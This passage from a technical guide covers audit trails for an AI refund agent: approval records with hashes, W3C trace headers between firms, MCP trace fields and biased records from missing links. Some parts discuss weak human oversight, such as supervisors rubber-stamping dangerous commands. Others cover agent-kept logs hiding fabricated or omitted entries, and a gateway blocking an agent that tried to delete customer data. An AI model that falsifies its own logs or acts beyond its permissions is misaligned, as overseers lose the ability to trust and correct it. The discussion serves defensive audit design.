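A trace split across storage blocks is harder to find by search than by its identifier. Grafana's trace store, Tempo, treats a trace as idle after 5 seconds by default, and spans that arrive later can be stored in a different block. If an investigator already has the trace identifier, Tempo collects the parts from all blocks. But a search for traces that contain both a draft and a payment may check each block separately and miss the trace because no single block contains both.

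Firm A keeps every trace, so it avoids the sampling problem, and two linked traces suit its 19-hour wait better. The supervisor's click usually has its own trace, so the payment's span can have two span links, one to the draft and one to the approval, if the saved state holds both identifiers.

### What the approval record should contain

Even with those links in place, the traces may show only that someone clicked a button. Current agent frameworks store little more than that by default. The framework Strands Agents records four attributes of a pause: its identifier, its name, the reason for it and the person's response. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, has a draft format for resuming a paused run. Its example contains the identifier of the pause, "approved: true" and the person's changes to the action. OpenAI's guide shows how to approve or reject a pending request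 but describes no field for the approver's name. Developers have to add any other details themselves.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a fuller record, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging what agents do, asks for much of the same information. For the refund, a sufficient record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
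| Approver | The supervisor's account and proof that they had signed in |
| Times | Request on Monday at 14:10, decision on Tuesday at 09:10 |
| Exact action | Pay 4,800 euros to the customer's account for ticket 7301, with a hash of this instruction |
| Information shown | A copy of everything on the approval screen, including the clerk's two-line summary |
| Edit | None, or the old version, the change and the new version |
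| Rule | "Refunds above 1,000 euros need a supervisor", version 12 |
| Source of the decision | A person, an earlier approval or an automatic rule |
| Links | The trace and span identifiers of the draft, and the number of this approval |

The rule needs a version because it may change. Without one, if Firm A raises the limit to 5,000 euros in June, an investigator in July would wonder why this refund needed approval. The agent can also change during a wait. OpenAI advises developers who expect long waits to save their code's version number with the paused run, so that the matching version can resume it.

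A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A program can therefore compare hashes to check whether a payment is exactly the one the supervisor approved.

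Both sides have to write the refund down in exactly the same way before they calculate the hash. In JSON, a common format for such data, one program can put the amount before the currency and another can put it after. One might also write 4800 and the other 4800.00. Either difference changes the hash, even though the refund is the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by using an encoding with fixed rules for the order of fields and the form of numbers.

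A matching hash shows that the stored record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was true to begin with. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a compromised logging program could suppress what really happened and store the hash of a harmless substitute.

So it matters which program writes the record. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's own chat interface logged a user's confirmation. But the firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to grant permission for that recipient and attachment, and the server's complete log shows no such permission. Zhao and colleagues consider this one email enough to contradict the claim. They also cite an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications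 in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. Linking the entries by hashes exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Firm A's approval software should therefore write the approval record, its payment service should keep its own log, and the agent should be unable to change either.

### An amount that changes after approval

Suppose the payment service is down when the supervisor approves the 4,800 euros at 09:10. At 09:25 the clerk adds to the ticket that the customer also paid 250 euros for delivery. At 09:30 the agent's software retries by running the agent again from the start. The language model reads the new text and drafts a refund of 5,050 euros. What happens next depends on the approval record:

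| What Firm A stores | What happens to the 5,050 euros |
|---|---|
| "Ticket 7301 approved" | The agent pays, and the payment looks approved |
| The approved amount, in a log that no program checks before paying | The agent pays, and an investigator can find the difference later |
| A hash of the approved payment, which the payment program checks | The program refuses to pay, and the supervisor gets a new request |

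The last row follows Bindschaedler and colleagues' design. A separate program holds the only password or key that can release money, so the agent can't pay on its own. Before paying, the program checks that the workflow passed through the required approval, that the approval was given under the rule in force for this run, and that the hash matches. Any change to the payment after approval invalidates the approval.

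The supervisor can also change the amount while approving it. Suppose they phone the warehouse, learn that only one of the four chairs was damaged, and reduce the refund to 1,200 euros. Bindschaedler and colleagues would store separate hashes of the agent's draft, the change and the result. The payment has to match the result. If the firm also keeps the texts behind the hashes, an investigator can apply the change to the draft and confirm that it produces the 1,200-euro payment. This check distinguishes the supervisor's edit from any other alteration, such as a new account number.

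Firm A could have avoided the second draft by resuming from saved results. In Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, a workflow engine stores the model's answers and doesn't call the model again when it replays a run after a restart. The amount would have stayed at 4,800 euros, but the clerk's new information would have gone unused.

A retry could also pay the customer twice. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each attempt includes a key derived from the hash of the approval record. A payment service that supports such keys recognises the second attempt and doesn't pay again. The key also links the payment service's log to the approval.

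The evidence for the design is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues converted 271,035 records of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions into their format. Wherever the original content survived, its recalculated hash matched the recorded value. This shows that the format can hold such decisions, but nobody has compared it with a working approval system. Bindschaedler and colleagues also found that none of the agent tools and workflow engines they surveyed made all of the design's checks without extra work.

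### Approved or examined

A complete record shows that someone using the supervisor's account approved a particular payment, but not whether the supervisor read the ticket first. The best recent data on how carefully people examine such requests comes from software developers using Claude Code, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, earlier Anthropic research found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

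Most commands are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

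These figures suggest that an approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approve about 97% of harmless ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89. A command with a 1% chance of being dangerous before the request would still have about a 0.9% chance after approval. This estimate is rough and combines rates from two different groups of people, but the evidence would still be weak if either rate were off by several points.

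Anthropic had an interest in this result, since the article argues for replacing most requests with an automatic check that the company developed. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. People seem to look harder at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, though some of those rejections may be more about taste than danger. A supervisor who sees three large refunds a day is in a different position from a developer who sees a hundred commands, so the 13.6% shouldn't be applied to Firm A.

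Some approvals are given without anyone examining the particular case. OpenAI's library lets a person approve a tool for the rest of a run, and for some tools it lets the developer's code approve requests. If the record contains only "approved", an investigator can't distinguish these approvals from a decision about a particular refund. A reused decision can also differ from the one the person would make if asked again. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated software that repeated an earlier decision whenever the context matched exactly. For writing suggestions, this would have avoided 72% of reviews, but in about 38% of those cases the person had decided differently.

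Firm A can collect some indirect evidence that a supervisor examined a request. Its approval software could log when the supervisor opened the request, whether they opened the customer's photo, and how many other requests they decided in the same hour. A supervisor who decides two seconds after opening a ten-page file almost certainly hasn't read it, but a ten-minute gap proves little, because they may have been doing something else. The firm could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a test refund with an obvious mistake. That would show how often its supervisors catch such mistakes, but not whether one of them examined this particular refund. Zhao and colleagues observe that even complete records can't establish what the approver understood.

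The copy of the approval screen can at least show what the supervisor could have noticed. The customer's photo of one broken chair next to three intact ones would have given the supervisor reason to question a full refund. If the screen showed only the clerk's "Warehouse confirms damage before loading. Full refund OK", even a careful supervisor would have had to phone the warehouse to find the mistake.

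## Passing trace identifiers from one company to another

In step 8 of the refund, Firm A's agent files a claim for the damage with Firm B. Suppose it sends the claim as a web request to Firm B's claims service. The request can carry a `traceparent` header, and both firms may well use tracing software that follows W3C's standard. The link can still break, because Firm A may choose not to send the header and Firm B may choose to ignore it. Each has reasons to be careful with the other's identifiers.

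### What W3C asks of the receiver

In W3C's rules, MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD a recommendation that a company can depart from for a good reason, and MAY a free choice. The basic rule for Firm B is that tracing software that receives a `traceparent` header MUST send one with any requests it makes in turn. So if Firm B's claims service asks a repair shop for a quote, the repair shop normally receives Firm A's trace identifier too, although it has never dealt with Firm A. Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET*, a post from a maker of tracing tools, criticises the standard for not defining how far a trace should travel.

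A companion header, `tracestate`, holds a list in which each tracing product can keep its own entry, with the newest on the left. In W3C's example, a request passes through two invented products, Congo and Rojo. The header starts as `congo=t61rcWkgMzE` and becomes `rojo=00f067aa0ba902b7,congo=t61rcWkgMzE`. If the request later returns to a system that uses Congo, Congo can find its last position in the trace, even though a competitor's product handled the request in between.

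Firm B has more freedom than the basic rule suggests:

| What Firm B's software does | W3C's position |
|---|---|
| Continues the trace and puts its own span's identifier in the parent field | The normal case |
| Passes `traceparent` on unchanged, as a simple relay might | Allowed, but it must then leave `tracestate` unchanged too |
| Restarts the trace | Allowed, but tracing vendors should keep restarts to a minimum |
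| Deletes another product's entry from `tracestate` | Allowed but discouraged, because it may break the link in someone else's system |
| Shortens a `tracestate` header that is too long | Allowed for whole entries only, starting with those over 128 characters. It should pass on at least 512 characters |

W3C also suggests a compromise between continuing and restarting every trace. A company could decide which connections it trusts and restart traces only at some of the others, for example when an outside service sends a log-in request.

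### What the identifiers reveal and what a stranger can do with them

A trace identifier is a random number that contains no information about Firm A, but Firm B can use it to link requests that carry the same one. Suppose the agent looks up the delivery on Firm B's public tracking page without logging in, then files the claim from Firm A's account. Both requests carry the same trace identifier because they belong to the same run, so Firm B can work out who made the anonymous look-up. W3C describes the general risk that a receiver may use information from one request to guess who sent another.

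The `tracestate` header may also show which monitoring software Firm A uses and in which version, which could help someone prepare an attack. Some tracing vendors put a customer's account number in the name of their entry in the header. A W3C draft from 2019 gives the example `fw529a3039@dt`, in which the part before the @ sign identifies the customer. W3C tells companies to keep confidential information out of the header or to leave the header out of external requests.

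Firm B's main worry is receiving false information. Anyone who has seen a trace identifier can attach it to other requests, so the identifier doesn't prove who sent them. An attacker could send thousands of requests with one identifier, and Firm B's store would combine them into a single useless trace. Honeycomb describes a similar problem with third parties who send trace headers by accident, leaving the receiver with traces that lack a root span or mix several unrelated calls. If baggage arrives with the headers, the receiver may also process personal data without knowing it.

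The sampled flag passes on the sender's choice to record a trace, and following it may add to the receiver's costs. W3C recommends that receivers respect the flag, but describes such flags as recommendations rather than strict rules because a sender may abuse them, have a bug or have much less traffic than the receiver.

Suppose Firm B's claims service gets a million requests a day and normally keeps traces for 1% of them. Firm A sends 200 of those requests, all with the flag set.

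| Firm B's rule | Traces kept per day if every caller sets the flag | Does Firm B keep the trace of Firm A's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag and keep 1% at random | 10,000 | With a probability of 1% |
| Respect the flag for everyone | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Respect it only for requests from Firm A's account | about 10,200 | Yes |

Respecting a stranger's flag can therefore multiply the storage bill by 100, while respecting a known partner's flag adds about 2%. W3C suggests distinguishing in this way between callers who have logged in and those who haven't. Firm B could also cap the number of traces it keeps for each caller, in case Firm A's software has a bug.

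### The dispute over "theoretical" risks

W3C's standard describes how a receiver could connect several requests but calls the privacy concerns about `traceparent` "theoretical rather than practical", an assessment W3C's own privacy reviewers disagreed with.

They discussed the draft on a call in November 2018. According to notes by Runnegar, someone suggested considering an audit of trace headers for personal data. Such an audit is difficult because an encrypted customer number can look like a random one. By August 2019, the draft partly addressed this problem. A sender could derive the number in the header from the current time with a reversible calculation, and the receiver could reverse it to check whether the time was plausible. W3C left the details to individual companies.

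The standard became a recommendation on 6 February 2020, and a week later Doty (2020) sent the working group a follow-up to the review. He called the "theoretical" sentence "incorrect and unhelpful", since the risks seemed entirely feasible and the standard itself included rules against them. He also objected to two neighbouring sentences about `tracestate`. The first lets vendors that are "extremely sensitive" to the exposure of personal information remove unknown entries. The next says vendors should not change the field. Doty asked whether removal was allowed, and whether "extremely sensitive" meant anything different from obeying privacy law. He proposed simply permitting the removal of values to limit disclosure.

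In May 2020 Doty reported that the working group had replied and intended to rewrite the passages. But the November 2021 edition, which contains only editorial updates, still includes all of them.

W3C put the remaining work into the next version, called Level 2. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2023) requires Level 2 to define ways of reducing the privacy risks, including fingerprinting (recognising a person or device by technical details). W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) repeats the requirement and says that some of the measures are expected to involve users' consent. In August 2025, more than five years after Doty's message, Level 2 was still a candidate, with completion planned for the end of that year. Sundaram (2022), asking for a privacy review, had hoped to finish by the end of 2022.

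A preview of a later draft, W3C's *Trace Context Level 3*, is slightly stricter about how receivers shorten a `tracestate` header that is too long. The 2021 edition strongly discourages using a list of permitted or forbidden entries to decide what to cut, and the draft says that software should not do it at all.

The risk is greater when the identifier comes from a browser than when it comes from another company. Firm B already knows that the claim comes from Firm A, so a shared identifier tells it little more. An identifier sent by a browser, however, could help a website recognise a person. W3C TAG's *Distributed Tracing WG*, a discussion by the body that examines the design of web standards, raised this point in a review of the baggage standard. In one example, a browser returned a trace identifier to a server, which the reviewers thought would make the identifier equivalent to a cookie.

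### Advice to the two firms

OpenTelemetry's code sends and reads W3C's headers by default, but its security advice is more cautious than the standard. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies ignore or clean the trace context in requests from services they don't own or trust. It also suggests that they may want to send no trace context to such services, because even internal trace and span identifiers might reveal something about their systems or business.

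By contrast, Salesforce's *set up cross system observability with correlation ids* (2026) tells developers to include a correlation identifier when they call another company's service, and to use `traceparent` if the other side supports it. The two pieces of advice fit different situations, since OpenTelemetry's warning is about outsiders in general, while Salesforce's customers have usually chosen the systems they connect to. Firm A is closer to the second situation because it has a contract with Firm B.

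Firm A could also give Firm B a trace identifier that it uses nowhere else. W3C allows both the sender and the receiver of a request to restart a trace. Firm A's software would begin a new trace for the claim request, add a span link back to the agent's run, and send Firm B only the new identifier. Firm B could not then connect the claim with the anonymous look-up, and the repair shop would receive a number that appears in no other company's records except Firm B's. If Firm B later asked about that number, Firm A could follow the span link to the run. Firm A would have to store one more link.

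### One identifier in two stores

If Firm A sends its ordinary trace identifier and Firm B continues the trace, neither firm can see the whole trace. Firm A's store contains a span for the outgoing request with nothing below it. Firm B's store contains the spans for handling the claim, but not the parent of the topmost one. Seeing the whole trace would require exporting one firm's spans to the other.

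The mission of W3C's working group includes a standard format for sharing trace data, and the group's 2025 charter lists the lack of one among the problems developers face. But the two specifications the group is chartered to produce cover only trace context and baggage. Two firms with different tracing products may therefore have to convert their records before combining them, even if both are willing to share.

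Firm B may also have kept no record, because its software can pass on Firm A's identifier correctly without storing a span of its own. Firm A couldn't tell from the header whether Firm B had stored one. W3C states that setting the sampled flag makes a complete recording more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Level 2 could make sampling across firms more consistent. Its main addition, according to Sundaram, is a flag showing that at least the last 7 bytes (56 bits) of the trace identifier are random. A receiver can then use those bits to decide whether to keep a trace. Firm B might keep a trace if the bits, read as a number, fall in the lowest 1% of the possible range. If another customer, Firm C, used the same method to keep 10% of its traces, every trace that Firm B kept from Firm C would also be in Firm C's store. The two stores would have 1% of the firms' shared traces in common, compared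 with 0.1% if each firm made independent random choices.

This doesn't help with the refund, because Firm A already keeps everything and Firm B would still keep only 1%. A dishonest caller could also choose identifiers in the lowest range to make Firm B store all of the caller's traces, so the method doesn't remove the need for a cap.

### The damage claim under three policies

The agent's claim request goes out with this header:

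`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b9c7c989f97918e1-01`

If Firm B records its spans, it can continue the trace, restart it, or restart it and keep a span link to the request.

| | Continue | Restart | Restart with a span link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier of Firm B's spans | `0af7…319c` | A new one, `4bf9…4736` | A new one, `4bf9…4736` |
| What Firm B stores of Firm A's identifiers | Trace and parent identifiers | Nothing | Trace and parent identifiers, in the span link |
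| Result if Firm B searches for `0af7…319c` | It finds its spans | It finds nothing | It finds its spans if its store can search span links |
| Effect of a forged identifier | Unrelated requests may share a trace | None | The trace is correct but has a false link |

Now suppose Firm A disputes the settlement two months later and asks Firm B how it handled the claim. If Firm B continued the trace, Firm A can quote the trace identifier and Firm B can look it up. The result may be cluttered, because if the agent filed claims for three customers in the same run, all three appear in one trace.

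If Firm B restarted the trace, the identifier is useless to it. Provided that Firm B's service returned a claim number and the agent stored it, the firms still have that number, which they can use like a ticket number to find the records on both sides. But if the agent sent the claim twice after a network failure, the claim number may not show which of the two requests Firm B accepted.

A span link keeps Firm B's traces tidy and still lets it find the exact request Firm A asks about. But Firm A doesn't know the new identifier, `4bf9…4736`, so it depends on Firm B to search. W3C plans a standard way for a service to return trace context in its response. Until software supports that, Firm B could include the new identifier in the response next to the claim number, and Firm A could store both.

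For a partner with a contract, restarting the trace with a span link is probably the best of the three options. It addresses most of Firm B's reasons for distrust and loses little traceability. For requests from strangers, restarting without a link is safer. Neither choice affects step 9, the adjuster's email, where the firms have to rely on the claim number and the email's `Message-ID`.

### Tool calls without headers

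So far the agent has sent its claim as an ordinary web request. Many agents instead call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other software. An MCP tool can run as a separate program on the same machine as the agent. The agent then writes its messages into a pipe, a channel that carries text from one program to another, and reads the answers from a second pipe. These messages have no HTTP headers, so they can't include a `traceparent` header.

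Headers can also fail to carry trace identifiers across a network when many messages share one long-lived connection. Dapr's workflows had this problem until engineers put the identifiers in the messages themselves.

MCP has adopted the same solution. A proposal known as SEP-414, from the Model Context Protocol project, describes how to carry trace context in `_meta`, a part of each message reserved for additional information. Suppose Firm B supplies a small MCP program for filing claims, and Firm A runs it next to its agent. The agent's message could look like this:

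```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "file_damage_claim",
    "arguments": { "delivery": "D-5512", "amount_eur": 4800 },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b9c7c989f97918e1-01",
      "tracestate": "congo=ucfJifl5GOE",
      "baggage": "ticket=7301"
    }
  }
}
```

| Part of the message | Purpose |
|---|---|
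| `id` | Matches the answer to this message. It isn't a trace identifier |
| `method`, `name` and `arguments` | Ask the program to file a claim of 4,800 euros for one delivery |
| `traceparent` | Has the same format as the web header and points to the agent's span for this call |
| `tracestate` | Holds the entry of Firm A's tracing product |
| `baggage` | Passes on the ticket number, which Firm B may also see |

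The claims program must read the trace context from `_meta` and make the agent's span the parent of its own. Then it must write a `traceparent` header into the web request it sends to Firm B. If the program leaves out either step, the trace breaks on Firm A's machine, before the request reaches Firm B.

SEP-414 mainly settles what to call the trace fields in MCP's `_meta`. Under MCP's usual rule, names in `_meta` begin with an internet domain so that different developers' additions don't clash. A developer who followed that rule might write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and software that looked for `traceparent` would miss it. The proposal therefore makes an exception for the three names that tracing tools already used.

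SEP-414 has reached final status. The Model Context Protocol's blog post on the release candidate (2026) presents the fixed names as a way to connect traces across different code libraries. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes for its 28 July specification (2026) includes the convention as a minor change. SEP-414 applies when a program sends trace context in `_meta` but doesn't require any program to send it, so an agent can support MCP fully and still break every trace.

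Two other changes in the July specification make the identifiers more useful. If a connection breaks while a tool is answering, the agent has to send the request again with a new `id`. A tool can also reply that it needs more input, and the agent then repeats the original request with the missing information. Any copy of the tool's server can handle the repeated request. In both cases, a trace identifier can show that the requests belong together if the agent's software reuses it.

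Other agent protocols have similar arrangements. The Agent Client Protocol connects AI agents to the programs people use them in, such as code editors, and it can also run over pipes. Cole (2025) proposed reserving the same three names in its `_meta` field so that the same tracing code could serve both protocols. The project added the convention to its documentation in December 2025 and marked the proposal as completed in June 2026. The Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents call one another, normally runs over HTTP and can use the ordinary headers.

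There seem to be no published figures on how many agents and tools pass trace context on. Cole names three pieces of MCP software that do: the official C# library and two add-ons for Python, TypeScript and Go. Developers who use other libraries may have to write the code themselves, as Red Hat's developers did when Llama Stack dropped the identifiers between agent and tool.

Companies often place a gateway between agents and tools to check what each agent may do. *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal from Kubernetes, an open-source project for running software on many machines, shows how tracing would work there. In its example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data and the gateway blocks the request. The request, the gateway's check of each rule and the refusal all appear in one trace. However, the example's `traceparent` header has a parent identifier of 8 digits, presumably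 shortened for readability, where the W3C standard requires 16. If a developer copied that format, any receiver that follows the standard would start a new trace instead of continuing the existing one.

The gateway in this example reads trace context from the HTTP header, while an MCP tool behind it may read `_meta`. If the gateway updates only the header, the tool's span will have the agent's span as its parent, and the gateway's check will appear on a separate branch. The trace stays connected, but a reader might think the agent reached the tool directly. SEP-414 doesn't cover cases where the two values differ, though a related proposal, SEP-2028, covers copying values from `_meta` into HTTP headers.

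The Kubernetes proposal also uses baggage to carry identifiers for the agent and for the user who gave it authority, and the gateway can use them to decide whether to allow an action. This may be reasonable inside one company, but across a company boundary the sender discloses its user's identifier, and the receiver would be basing security decisions on text that anyone can write. Firm B should instead rely on the log-in details that come with the request.

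### Calls to a model vendor

Step 5 of the refund also crosses a company boundary if Firm A's agent uses a language model that another company runs. The agent sends the ticket and the refund policy to the vendor's endpoint and gets back a draft. In Red Hat's example trace, the language model took up nearly all the time. When an outside vendor runs the model and shares none of its own spans, the customer sees all of the model's time as a single span.

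Firm A can record a lot about such a call from its own side. The Kubernetes example stores the model's exact version name, the number of tokens (the units in which models process text) sent and received (1,247 and 89), and the call's duration (342 milliseconds). Firm A can also store the full text in both directions. It can't see whether the vendor's software filtered or added to the text, used a stored result or, if the service allows it, searched the web before answering. Firm A could send a `traceparent` header, but W3C's standard doesn't give it the right to see the vendor's spans.

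Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that accountability loses its basis in evidence when agents delegate decisions across such commercial boundaries. He compares four kinds of decision system by how fully they could supply six types of information about a decision, such as its context, its logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules could supply five of the six completely, while AI agents could supply none completely. He based these scores on the design of each kind of system and did not measure running systems. The scores also seem too pessimistic for Firm A, which can itself record the context of the refund and the supervisor's approval. His argument is stronger for the logic of the decision, because Firm A cannot see what happens inside the vendor's service.

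Vendors commonly return their own identifier with each response, and Firm A should store it in the span for the call. If Firm A later suspects that the vendor's service altered the ticket's text before the model produced the 4,800-euro draft, it can ask the vendor about that specific request. Whether it gets an answer depends on how long the vendor keeps its records and what it is willing to disclose.

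## What missing links do to the account of the work

Firm A can repair many of the refund's eight links, but no repair works every time. Even a small chance of failure at each link adds up over the whole chain.

### Counting the fragments

Suppose a piece of work has k links, each of which survives independently with probability p. The record stays whole only if every link survives, which happens with probability pᵏ. Each missing link splits the record into one more fragment, so the expected number of fragments is 1 + k(1 − p).

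If Firm A loses one link in ten, all eight of the refund's links survive with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. More than half of its refunds would therefore have an incomplete record, and a refund's record would be split into 1.8 fragments on average.

In practice, software can carry four of the links: from the email to the agent, from the ticket to the draft, from the approval to the payment, and from the payment to the claim. The other four depend on what somebody reads, says, types or clicks. If each software link survives 99% of the time and each human link 50%, the whole chain survives with probability 0.99⁴ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and the expected number of fragments is 1 + 4 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.04.

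These percentages are invented, but they show why Firm A should spend its effort on the human links. Making all four software links perfect would raise the chance of a complete record only from 6.0% to 6.25%. Raising a single human link from 50% to 99% would nearly double it, to 12%.

The formula for the number of fragments holds even if links fail together, but pᵏ requires them to fail independently. If the tracing store loses all eight links for one refund in ten and no others, each link still survives 90% of the time. The average is still 1.8 fragments, because a tenth of the refunds have nine fragments and the rest have one. But 90% of the refunds now have a complete record, instead of the 43% that pᵏ gives.

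Links in office work probably fail together to some extent. The same clerk reads the ticket, makes the call and types the summary, so a clerk who keeps poor notes damages two links at once. A shared cause also means the refunds with incomplete records have something in common, so conclusions from the complete records may not apply to them.

### Which links people leave out

Software projects provide unusually good evidence on this problem. They keep bug reports in one system and code changes in another. A developer who fixes a bug submits a change, called a commit, with a short message. The two records are linked only if the developer types the bug's number into that message, much as Firm A's warehouse worker has to type a ticket number.

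In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) collected these links for five open-source projects and used existing data for a sixth, AspectJ. For the five, they searched commit messages for numbers that looked like bug references. They accepted a match only if the bug existed and its report showed work on a fix within seven days of the commit. When they checked the results by hand, they found six missed links among 1,500 messages and six false ones among 30,000. Nearly all the links still missing were therefore ones that nobody had typed into a commit message.

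The last two columns of the table show how many bugs the person who closed the report had already fixed.

| Project | Fixed bugs | Share with a link | Median experience, all fixed bugs | Median experience, linked bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 31% | 188 | 457 |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 39% | 179 | 218 |
| Netbeans | 68,299 | 55% | 227 | 277 |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 8% | 149 | 219 |
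| Apache web server | 1,383 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 31% | 114 | 89 |

Experienced people were over-represented among the linked fixes in every project except AspectJ, although the evidence for Apache was weak. Bird and colleagues also found that developers linked serious bugs less often than minor ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In Apache, 63% of minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of "blockers", the most severe category. More severe bugs were also less likely to have links in Gnome and in the researchers' own Eclipse data, but not in an older, less complete set of Eclipse links. At Apache's rates, 100 minor bugs and 100 blockers would yield 63 linked minor bugs and 15 linked blockers. Someone who saw only the linked bugs would think that blockers made up 19% of all bugs instead of half.

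The researchers found no evidence that developers omitted more links shortly before a release, as they might under time pressure. Linking also did not improve as projects grew older.

Linked fixes can be a representative sample even when their share is low, as in AspectJ. Three people closed 81% of its bugs, and each linked between 20% and 30% of their fixes, regardless of severity. Netbeans had a much higher share of links but a less representative sample. To judge its records, Firm A therefore has to find out which clerks and which kinds of refund the missing links belong to, as well as how many are missing.

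To see whether such gaps affect conclusions, Bird and colleagues tested BugCache, a program that predicts where in the code bugs will occur. Trained on all the linked bugs in one Eclipse data set, it caught about 90% of them at every level of severity. When trained only on critical bugs, it did better on severe bugs than on minor ones. When trained only on bugs that experienced people had closed, it did poorly on bugs closed by anyone else. The experiment shows that bias in the links can carry over into predictions. It doesn't show how much damage the real gaps did, because the researchers exaggerated the bias on purpose and could test the program only on linked bugs. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022) still consider inaccurate bug labels a severe threat to the validity of bug prediction research.

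Bird and colleagues couldn't tell which of the unlinked commits were bug fixes. For *The Missing Links*, Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010) therefore had a core developer of the Apache web server go through every commit from a six-week period, about 500 in all. The developer compared versions of the code, looked for related bug reports and reconstructed the missing links by hand. The paper reports "serious and consequential problems" in the data. The study covers only six weeks of one project, partly because the method takes so much of an expert's time.

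The bias could run the other way at Firm A, where clerks might document a 4,800-euro refund more carefully than a 40-euro one because an auditor may ask about it. But there too, whether someone types a link probably depends on the person and the case.

### Gaps that software leaves

Links that software records automatically also get lost, even inside a single company. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, examined 6.5 million traces Meta collected on one day in December 2022. Many call paths, especially deep ones, broke off early because Meta limits how much it traces, records got lost, or a program had no tracing code. For a service that ranks items such as posts in a user's feed, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended there in a placeholder for a program whose own record was missing. But the average trace from this service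 was 2.3 levels deep, so most of its traces were unaffected.

Huye's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, gives later figures from a comparison of data published by Alibaba and Uber. A hole is a run of one or more missing records along a path. The last column gives the approximate 99th percentile for the number of holes per trace, counting only traces with at least one hole.

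| Data | Traces examined | Traces with a hole | Holes per affected trace, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, one hour in 2021 | 1.6 million | 41% | 84 |
| Alibaba, one hour in 2022 | 40 million | 10% | 17 |
| Uber | 0.5 million | 6% | 193 |

The difference between Alibaba's two years of traces may not be an improvement, because the traces could come from different applications. According to the dissertation, 99% of Alibaba's 2021 traces broke at least one of the company's own rules for the data, but the most common fault was a missing second copy of a record, which doesn't change the shape of the trace.

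The holes are not spread evenly. If they were equally likely in every Uber trace, only about 3% of the affected traces would have more than one. Instead, the worst 1% have around 200. Size may partly explain this, since a trace with thousands of calls has more records that can go missing. Huye also suspects that overloaded programs drop records, which would make unusual requests the most likely to go missing. Neither company has confirmed the cause.

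Discarding incomplete traces makes the bias worse. In a sample of the 2021 traces, Huye first left out every trace with a fault that affected its structure, and the remaining traces averaged 12 calls. With the damaged traces repaired as far as possible, the average was 33. Using only intact traces would have underestimated the average number of calls by almost two thirds.

Some bias of this kind appears even if links fail at random. If each link has a 90% chance of surviving, a case with two links stays whole 81% of the time and a case with eight links only 43%. A manager at Firm A who studies only complete records will therefore see too large a share of simple refunds, such as those the agent settles without a phone call.

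DOCC Lab's *Characterizing microservice architectures* summarises an earlier 2024 study of Alibaba's data. In that study, researchers could accurately rebuild 58% of the 2021 traces and 86% of the 2022 traces without repairs. A repair program that used duplicate information in the records raised those shares to 84% and 99%.

No comparable measurements seem to exist for AI agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to detect faults in agent runs, reports 64 spans in one representative run and up to a few hundred in others. A run with 64 spans in one tree has 63 parent links. If each link survived 99% of the time, independently of the others, the tree would stay whole in 53% of runs. At 99.9%, it would stay whole in 94%. The researchers recorded these runs themselves, so their traces can't show how often companies lose such links in daily use.

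*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a design that would make some losses visible. It records each handoff between two agents as two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. A send span without a matching receive span would indicate either a failed handoff or a missing record.

### How fragments mislead

Suppose Firm A reviews its agent by reading the traces. The agent's run in step 5 may contain dozens of spans, while the clerk's phone call has none. If the warehouse worker found a photo of the damage and the clerk asked the right questions, they did the investigating and the agent turned their result into a draft. But a reviewer who sees only the trace will credit the agent with finding out what happened. The reviewer will also blame the agent for other people's mistakes. If the clerk wrote "Full refund OK" when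 only one of the four chairs was damaged, the refund will look like poor judgement by the agent.

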